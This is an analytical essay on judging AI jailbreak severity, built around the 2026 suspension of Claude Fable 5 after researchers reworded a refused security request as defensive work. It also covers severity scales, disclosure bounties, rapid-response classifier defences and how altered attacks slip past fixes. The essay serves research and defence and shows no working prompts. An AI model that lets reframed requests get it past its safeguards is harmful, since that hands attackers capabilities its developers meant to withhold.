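A jailbreak adds little danger if the attacker could have got the same answer from an older model, a free tool or a textbook. Counts of jailbreaks don't measure this. Far fewer of the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5 than on Claude Opus 4.7, but those few could still be more dangerous if one of them produced a harmful answer that no jailbreak of the older model could.

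Anthropic distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two less serious kinds. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request that is probably harmless but blocked as a safety margin, or at worst one that is ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. Widening the safety margin makes minor jailbreaks more common, because the developer then blocks more harmless behaviour that somebody can unlock. A company could therefore make its model safer by widening the margin and still receive twice as many reports of jailbreaks.

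Some reported jailbreaks, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, aren't safety failures. Anthropic publishes these prompts itself and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5, went offline for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic had released it on June 9 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic, who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection.

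Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon called administration officials about this on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. President Trump approved the decision to restrict access soon afterwards, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

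On Friday, June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes, Fortune (2026) reports. The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

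The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an additional classifier.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to act first. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, the government was concerned about advanced cyber capabilities reaching people who shouldn't have them. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early Friday trying to persuade the company. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said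 that a fix or a pause would have prevented the affair.

Anthropic's side says there was no sign before the warning that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave no details of the threat, and Anthropic says the written order lacked specifics too. Both sides' accounts come largely from unnamed people with an interest in the outcome, so it's unclear from the public record who is right about the warning.

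### What the Amazon finding showed

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. The company tested less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when the researchers reworded it as ordinary defensive work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. She doesn't consider this a bypass of the safeguards, because defenders need this kind of help to find flaws,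 repair them and check the repairs.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models, some of them Chinese, could review code for flaws in a similar way (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). The letter is good evidence that specialists considered such help common, but weaker evidence about this particular jailbreak, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

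She and Anthropic may both be right about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but that doesn't fully answer the government's worry. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code they had planted flaws in. Models weaker than Fable 5 could find those flaws, so the result doesn't show what the same method would have produced on code whose flaws only the strongest model could find.

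An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because they hadn't surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a jailbreak is serious because of the model it unlocks, even if the first person to use it got only ordinary output. Anthropic instead judged the jailbreak by its output. A test with harder code, comparing Fable 5 under the jailbreak with Mythos 5, would have addressed both concerns. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the only evidence it has published is the comparison with weaker models.

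Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor is also somewhat inconsistent with its own classifier rules, which put exploit development in the "high-risk dual use" category that it means to block, rather than among the routine tasks it blocks only as a precaution. The exploit demonstration looks minor only because every other model tested could write the exploit too.

Moussouris also predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the percentage but gives no independent measurement. So Anthropic could block the technique, but doing so weakened the model for defenders, as Moussouris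 had predicted, because the classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Her review also became part of the dispute. Kahn, citing Axios, reports that the administration distrusted her politics and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made relations worse. The two sides had not agreed on a test of severity or on who should judge it.

### Anthropic's severity scale

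After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. The scale has four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
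|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
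| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could help expert hackers a great deal and still be very hard to operate. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If the model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker must already have the expertise to pick those three out.

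The scorer begins with capability gain, which runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that scores 0 there gets the lowest level, CJS-0 or "informational", whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Reviewers may raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer can't fix it soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

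The rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result after it has been scored. But the developer can still influence the scores, especially the one for capability gain, where a zero ends the process. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the capability gain was zero or close to it. At zero, the finding would be CJS-0 even though the technique was simple and needed no rare skill. Someone who shared the government's view would have scored capability gain higher. The scale narrows that disagreement, though it doesn't remove it, to whether other available tools can do the same work, which a third party could test.

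0DIN's older score shows how much the choice of criteria matters. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × R + 0.30 × F)

where V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models affected, R the share of harmful subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and F the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works in two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80%. It scores 6.95 out of 10.

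0DIN's formula is useful for judging how general a weakness is, but it doesn't measure harm, because it leaves out whether the answers give an attacker anything new. A technique that worked perfectly on every model and subject would score 10 even if all the answers were in a public library. Getting the same output from many companies' models raises a technique's 0DIN score, but it is a reason to score the capability gain lower on Anthropic's scale.

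### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find the flaw, first in December 2021 and then today.

In the 2021 cases, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives the attacker something he couldn't have gotten elsewhere and rates as more severe. A technique that could find only this flaw would score zero for breadth, but reviewers could still raise its level, because an unknown critical flaw in common software is one of the reasons for doing so.

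Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each case, and only the tools available elsewhere have changed.

Any CJS rating needs a date, because a jailbreak's severity can rise or fall over time. It falls as other tools catch up, but if someone posts a secret technique online, the technique's discoverability score quickly rises. The CVSS base score of a software flaw, by contrast, is supposed to stay constant.

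Progress in other tools can also change what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but to let it find those that many models can. As those models improve, fewer vulnerabilities are off limits. Anthropic later let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, so some requests that took a jailbreak in June may not have needed one in September.

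### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes its four components, each scored from 0 to 3. They correspond closely to Anthropic's axes.

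| | Anthropic's draft scale | The Forum's framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| New ability for the attacker | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| Range of uses | Breadth | Capability scope |
| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| Effort to find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring; otherwise one of four scores in a sum | Sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating |
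| Baseline | Tools available at the time | Tools available at the time |

The two frameworks differ mainly in how far other factors can outweigh capability gain. In Anthropic's sum, a jailbreak with a small capability gain can still get a high total if it is broad, easy to use and already public. Another that gives experts a dangerous new ability may lose points because it is narrow and hard to find. Anthropic's reviewers may raise a level but not lower it, so they can correct only the second case. In the Forum's framework, capability gain limits how far the other three components can move the rating in either direction, so a trivial jailbreak can't be rated severe just because it is popular.

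That seems the better design for a measure of danger. A famous trick that gives attackers nothing new may embarrass a developer, but it doesn't need the same response as a secret technique that lets a novice shut down a hospital's computers. The design also makes the result depend even more on the score for capability gain, which is often the hardest to judge because the scorer has to know what every other available model and tool can do that month.

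Both scales come from companies that sell the models and so have a commercial reason to see most jailbreaks as minor. Outside scorers with access to the evidence could reduce this problem. The Forum calls version 1.0 an initial release that it will test on different jailbreaks, and it invited public comments until December 21, according to Kumari.

Microsoft suggests judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or automated actions the jailbreak triggered. This suits a company deciding how to respond to an incident. The same jailbreak might only produce rude text in a shopping assistant but expose customer records in an agent that can read the company's files. This approach is less suitable for ranking newly found jailbreaks, because a dangerous one may have had no consequences yet.

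### Severity and frequency over time

If jailbreaks differ this much in severity, the number found each year can stay the same while the danger falls. In the hypothetical figures below, testers find 40 jailbreaks in each of two years. Neither scale quantifies how much worse each level is than the last, so the weights use an assumed factor of five.

| Level | Weight | Found in year 1 | Found in year 2 |
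|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | 0 | 20 | 32 |
| CJS-1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| CJS-2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| CJS-3 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| CJS-4 | 125 | 1 | 0 |
| Total found | | 40 | 40 |
| Weighted total | | 240 | 16 |

The number of jailbreaks doesn't change, but the weighted total falls by 93%. Someone could cite this record to argue either that attackers find as many jailbreaks as ever or that the models have become safer.

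The weighted total is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on a few rare finds. If testers missed one critical jailbreak in year 2, the total should have been 141 instead of 16. Even if they find one critical jailbreak a year on average, they will find none in about 37% of years by chance. The drop from four jailbreaks rated CJS-3 or above to none is better evidence. If the true average were still four a year, testers would find none in only about 2% of years, assuming they searched equally hard in both years.

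Even a real fall in severity needn't mean that safeguards improved. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a jailbreak that gave attackers a unique ability when a flagship model came out might, a year later, give them nothing that they couldn't get from an open-weight model. The jailbreak would then be less severe, but the public would be no safer and might be less safe.

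Testers can correct for this by rating both years' jailbreaks against the same tools. Suppose they rescore the four severe jailbreaks from year 1 against the tools of year 2, and all four drop to CJS-0. The apparent improvement from four to none may then come entirely from the change in baseline. If three of the four still rate as severe, the comparison is three against none, and better safeguards become a more likely explanation.

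Anthropic's baseline of existing tools also includes weaker AI models. If that includes what an attacker can get by jailbreaking them, one developer's poor safeguards make jailbreaks of other developers' models look less severe. For example, FAR.AI's static attacks could already get past Grok 4.5's safeguards cheaply, so a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would score lower if Grok 4.5 could do the same work.

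New models can have the opposite effect. When a developer releases a model that can do something no existing tool can, a jailbreak of that model can score higher than any jailbreak of its predecessor. Severe jailbreaks could then become more common even if the total number fell. This is more likely if the most capable models keep nearly all their ability when jailbroken, as tests of recent Claude models suggest. The trend in severity therefore depends both on how fast the best models outpace the other tools available to attackers and on how well developers defend those models.

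## What happens after a jailbreak is reported

A deployed model is also harder to jailbreak if its developer fixes known jailbreaks quickly and the fixes last. The number of hours experts need to find a new jailbreak doesn't measure this, because an attacker can instead copy an old one from the internet if it still works.

Suppose that public jailbreaks of a model appear at random, r of them a day on average, and that each works for d days before the developer blocks it. The chance that at least one works on a given day is then

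1 − e^(−r × d)

If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days on average and each works for three days, someone who copies other people's jailbreaks will find a working one on about 10% of days. If each works for 60 days, that rises to about 86%. Two models that take experts equally long to break could therefore differ greatly in how often people can copy a working jailbreak. A jailbreak works for more days in total if the fix is slow or if it starts working again after a fix.

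After receiving a report, a developer has to grade it, reproduce the jailbreak, change the safeguards, test the change and decide what the finder may publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on who may report a jailbreak and what the finder may say about it, but they have published much less about the steps in between.

### Where a report can go

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) surveyed the channels developers offer to outside researchers. It concluded that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. The table combines this survey with the companies' own pages.

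| Developer | Channel for jailbreak reports | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Private bounty, by application, $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic, biology | Private bounty, by application, up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement covers even fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Fable 5) | Open to anyone, unpaid | Finder may publish once the timing is coordinated |
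| Google | Feedback button and legal form inside the product | No promise of a response |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | Not given |
| xAI | Email address | Not given |

Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so both would benefit if companies took outside reports more seriously and paid for more of them. Anyone can check the terms they quote, but their accounts of how companies treated them give only their side.

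OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from the public bounty for safety problems it launched in March, though it may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear remedy. For biology jailbreaks, it runs private programmes instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications for two months and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all five of its test questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

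According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a researcher who isn't accepted into one of these programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This may slightly overstate the problem. In 2024 Anthropic invited anyone with a safety concern to email it enough detail to replicate the issue, and OpenAI's older bounty rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes, directed people to a separate form. However, the existence of these channels doesn't show that anyone responds to the reports.

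xAI is the clearest example. The security contact file of xAI gives an email address for jailbreak reports, and xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises, "We take every report seriously." In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to that address. He included screenshots of several very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else.

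A single report can't show how xAI usually behaves, and its staff may have fixed the problem without telling the person who reported it. But someone who hears nothing back doesn't know whether the jailbreak still works, so he can't judge when it is safe to discuss it.

Google says it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty programme because they are problems with a model's content, and fixing these "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" that don't suit rewards for individual reports. SecurityWeek reports that Google still encourages researchers to report such problems. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the channels inside Google's product, they could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but neither option let them describe a method that works on many questions.

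OpenAI gave a similar reason in its older rules, that safety problems in models are not separate bugs that a developer can fix directly. This is partly true, since AISI still expected to find similar jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had worked to fix the ones AISI found. But the argument is about whether to pay for individual reports, and it doesn't explain why a finder shouldn't have a secure way to send one and get an answer. OpenAI now pays for universal biology jailbreaks, so it evidently finds such reports useful.

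Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies prefer not to know about jailbreaks. Legal scholars have warned that a company's records of its models' risks could later help someone sue it for negligence. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This suggests that developers worry about lawsuits, but it isn't evidence that any of them ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. A small or badly organised safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

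### Grading and reproducing the jailbreak

The company that receives a jailbreak report usually also decides how serious the jailbreak is. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to the company's latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and its own discretion to set payments, and pays more for more detailed and accurate answers.

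Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have a reason to understate successful attacks if they boast that their models withstand outside red-teaming. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't promise to act. The bounties are some evidence against this suspicion, because a company that didn't want to hear about jailbreaks wouldn't offer $50,000 for them. Still, a company that pays for a jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement can learn from it without publicly admitting how serious it was.

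Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies, and ideally to let finders appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the decision would count in published statistics. In biology, a very detailed rubric could show an attacker which information matters most. That is a good reason to restrict who sees the rubric, but not to let the developer be the only judge. The severity scales drafted by Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum cover only cybersecurity, so they don't help here.

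The developer also has to confirm that the jailbreak works. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why this is harder than with ordinary software, where the same input normally has the same effect. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If Google's staff can't reproduce a result, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the result appears only about once in a hundred tries.

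If a prompt works 1% of the time, there is about a 37% chance that 100 independent tries will all fail. Staff would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A reliable universal jailbreak should be much easier to confirm, so this problem mostly affects less serious reports, but it can still cost the finder money. Under the rules of its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic won't reward a report that isn't detailed enough to reproduce.

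### Blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, noting that some methods can block a whole class of attacks after the developer has seen only a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested five such methods in *Rapid Response*. They reasoned that no defence was likely to stop every attack, so developers should watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly.

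Peng and colleagues used six kinds of attack, including ciphers, long conversations and prompts filled with examples of compliance. In the hardest version of the test, the defender saw one successful example of each. A language model summarised how the example worked and made 1,000 attempts per kind of attack to write similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers call this step "jailbreak proliferation".

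In the most effective method, they then retrained an input classifier on the new prompts and on harmless conversations from WildChat. They set its threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless requests as before. They tested it against two sets of attacks on harmful requests that it hadn't seen, one using the same kinds of attack as the examples and the other using altered versions, such as a different code or an additional instruction to the model.

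The retrained classifier cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% for the altered versions. If an altered attack had worked half the time before the fix, it would now work about 3% of the time. An attacker who made 100 independent tries would still succeed at least once about 96% of the time. The fix would therefore stop someone who tries a few copied prompts, but not someone who keeps varying them, unless the developer noticed the repeated attempts and banned that person.

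Most of the benefit came from the generated prompts. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the original examples, the average attack success rate over both sets of attacks was 12%. Adding the generated prompts cut it to about 1.3%. In a different method, a language model wrote rules to match patterns in the text. This method also did well against the attacks it had seen but much worse against altered ones, which people are likely to try if a developer blocks only the wording of a reported jailbreak.

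The experiment shows that a defender can learn a lot from one example, but it is limited evidence about today's products. The chat models were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, guarded by a single input classifier from 2024. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, and nobody designed a new attack after studying the repaired system. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might find ways around it. False positives may also be more common in practice than the low number measured, because the researchers trained the classifier on conversations from WildChat and measured refusals on the same collection.

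Peng and colleagues also measured speed by the number of examples the defender needed, rather than in hours or days. In practice, the developer must first notice the jailbreak, then train, test and release the new classifier. They assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after the user had received it. They therefore recommend rapid response mainly for harm that requires a long series of exchanges, which gives the developer time to act. The repair would come too late to prevent harm from a single very dangerous answer.

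### Whether the fix holds

In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tests the jailbreak again. It also has a rapid response team and runs automated searches for new jailbreaks while the model is in use. The system card doesn't state how long a fix usually takes after a report, or how many blocked jailbreaks later worked again.

The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 show that developers can block a particular jailbreak. But AISI's expectation for GPT-5.6 suggests that the underlying weakness can remain after the original prompt stops working. For GPT-5.5, AISI couldn't check the final fix.

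A retest also needs enough attempts. If a patched jailbreak fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). This limit assumes the tester repeats the same attack. Testing reworded versions matters more, because an attacker whose prompt stops working will change it.

A fix can also disappear when the developer replaces the model. The classifiers that read GPT-5.6's internal signals rely on patterns specific to one model, so OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model. Refusal training has to carry over too, and a newer model doesn't automatically keep all of its predecessor's resistance. In OpenAI's tests of the most serious biology requests, with the other safeguards switched off, GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe answers 95.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3%. The difference is small, and the tests didn't repeat old jailbreaks.

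0DIN tested its jailbreak catalogue on three Anthropic models, which comes close to measuring whether old jailbreaks return. But readers can't tell from the totals for each model whether any jailbreak that worked on a newer model had failed on an older one. To measure recurrence, a tester would have to track each jailbreak separately, record when the developer fixed it, and retry it after every later change to the model or its safeguards.

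### What the finder may publish

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they are in it. Without permission, they may not reveal any jailbreak, even one that has been fixed, or any details of the classifiers. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be dangerous. The case for permanent secrecy is weaker. In ordinary cybersecurity, people who found a flaw traditionally kept it secret for a few months while the company fixed it, then published it. In the meantime, they could privately tell other affected companies. It isn't clear that the two biology agreements let a finder warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

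This could matter often, because one technique can work on several companies' models. Timm and colleagues tested 500 expert-chosen attacks. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 231 were universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have been universal jailbreaks of both. A researcher who reported one of these to only one of the companies under such an agreement might leave the other company's model exposed.

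Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but allow a general description after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. The waiting period works less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws, since a general description could help people find variants that the fix missed. Keeping the prompts secret reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

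Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and people who find a jailbreak may also report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the model's suspension, not to a difference in risk. They may be right about the timing, but a published biology jailbreak could do more harm than most cybersecurity ones, so the stricter rules for biology don't necessarily exist to protect Anthropic's reputation.

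Strict agreements can also discourage capable people from taking part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one online commenter who said the GPT-5.5 biology bounty suited his interests but signing the agreement was "a lot to ask". Some people who find jailbreaks post them on social media instead, where attackers can copy them before the developer has blocked them.

The main problem in measuring the trend is that successful attacks disappear from public view. Suppose that participants in a private bounty find three universal jailbreaks of one model and none of its successor, and the developer announces neither result. Outsiders can't see the improvement, and they couldn't see a decline if the results were reversed. When a model has a private bounty, a lack of published jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has found one.

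### Shared guidance and legal duties

OpenAI's outline and the experiments by Peng and colleagues show that some incident-response practice for attacks through prompts has been published, although people sometimes claim there is none. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds general guidance for AI developers and distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

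| Activity | When it happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, usually by choice | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria | Informing a government authority |
| Incident response | As soon as a company identifies an incident | Containing the harm and repairing the system |

The Forum advises companies to name an incident response team in advance, write playbooks, and practise escalating serious cases. It warns that a duty to report incidents doesn't give anyone the ability to handle them. The advice is sensible but applies to almost any emergency. The brief has no step-by-step procedure for handling a jailbreak and no target for how quickly a developer should block one. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded from the Fable 5 affair that the industry had no consistent approach to evaluating and responding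 to jailbreaks.

The Forum has made more progress on sharing. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, including jailbreaks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, but xAI does not. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies were using the agreement. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* stated that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and had used what they received to improve their safeguards.

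So at least some jailbreaks reach other companies. The Forum hasn't said how many, how quickly they arrived, or how many the recipients blocked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish figures on how much members use the agreement.

Most jailbreaks probably fall outside legal duties to report incidents. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. Both laws define these incidents largely by harm that has occurred, such as deaths. If a researcher reports a jailbreak before anyone has misused it, the developer would usually have nothing to report under either law, however dangerous the jailbreak is.

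Safety specialists would call the first case a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines how nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries handle near misses, compulsory thresholds and voluntary reports. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses better, because a broad legal duty could overwhelm authorities with minor reports and make companies less willing to share early warnings. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they would be subject to such a duty. A duty limited to universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects would produce far fewer reports and avoid much of the problem.

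### Jailbreaks in real misuse

Real attackers use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, explosive devices and planning attacks. They also cite Russian cybercriminals' use of jailbreaks. These cases show that some dangerous groups consider jailbreaking worth learning, but not how often they succeed or which safeguards stop them.

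Developers also publish cases of misuse. The Future of Life Institute lists several OpenAI reports from 2024 and 2025 on influence operations, hacking and other malicious uses of its models. Such reports can include only the misuse the company has detected, and some misuse needs no jailbreak because each request looks harmless. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many people tried to jailbreak the model for a harmful purpose, including those who failed or escaped notice.

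Changes in detection can even reverse the apparent trend. Suppose 100 criminals jailbreak a model in one year and the developer detects 10% of them. The next year only 50 succeed, but better monitoring detects 30%. Known cases rise from 10 to 15 even though successful misuse has halved, and the developer would have none to publish if it stopped looking.

### FLARE-AI and a clearing house

Since 1988, an independent cybersecurity body called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has accepted reports of software flaws, helped the affected companies arrange repairs, and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, so people who find a flaw don't have to work out where to report it at each company. The project is at an early stage,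 and AI companies can still choose not to respond.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to create a clearing house for jailbreaks. It would verify the identities of people who find jailbreaks, accept their reports all year, and work with outside specialists to grade the reports on a common scale. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy while the developers worked on a fix. Afterwards it would help the finders publish, and pay them from a fund that developers contributed to.

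The clearing house would solve the problem of a finder who may warn only one company, and it would take grading away from the developer. But a central collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services, so it would need very good security. Developers that paid for the clearing house might also gain influence over its grades.

Notifying governments immediately could be the hardest part to agree on. After the suspension of Fable 5, developers may fear that a clearing house would make suspensions more common. But in that case, an independent grade would have given Anthropic and the government a shared starting point.

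The clearing house would publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time each developer took to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that policymakers and the public can't currently see how quickly developers respond. The frequency and time to fix would give rough values for r and d in the formula for a copier's chances. The number of reports would need careful interpretation, because it would also rise if more people searched for jailbreaks or if the rewards increased.

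Their list doesn't include whether blocked jailbreaks later start working again. A developer could block every reported jailbreak within a day and do very well in the published figures, even if half of them worked again on its next model. The clearing house could measure this by keeping the jailbreaks it receives and rerunning them, along with reworded versions, whenever a developer releases a new model or changes its safeguards.
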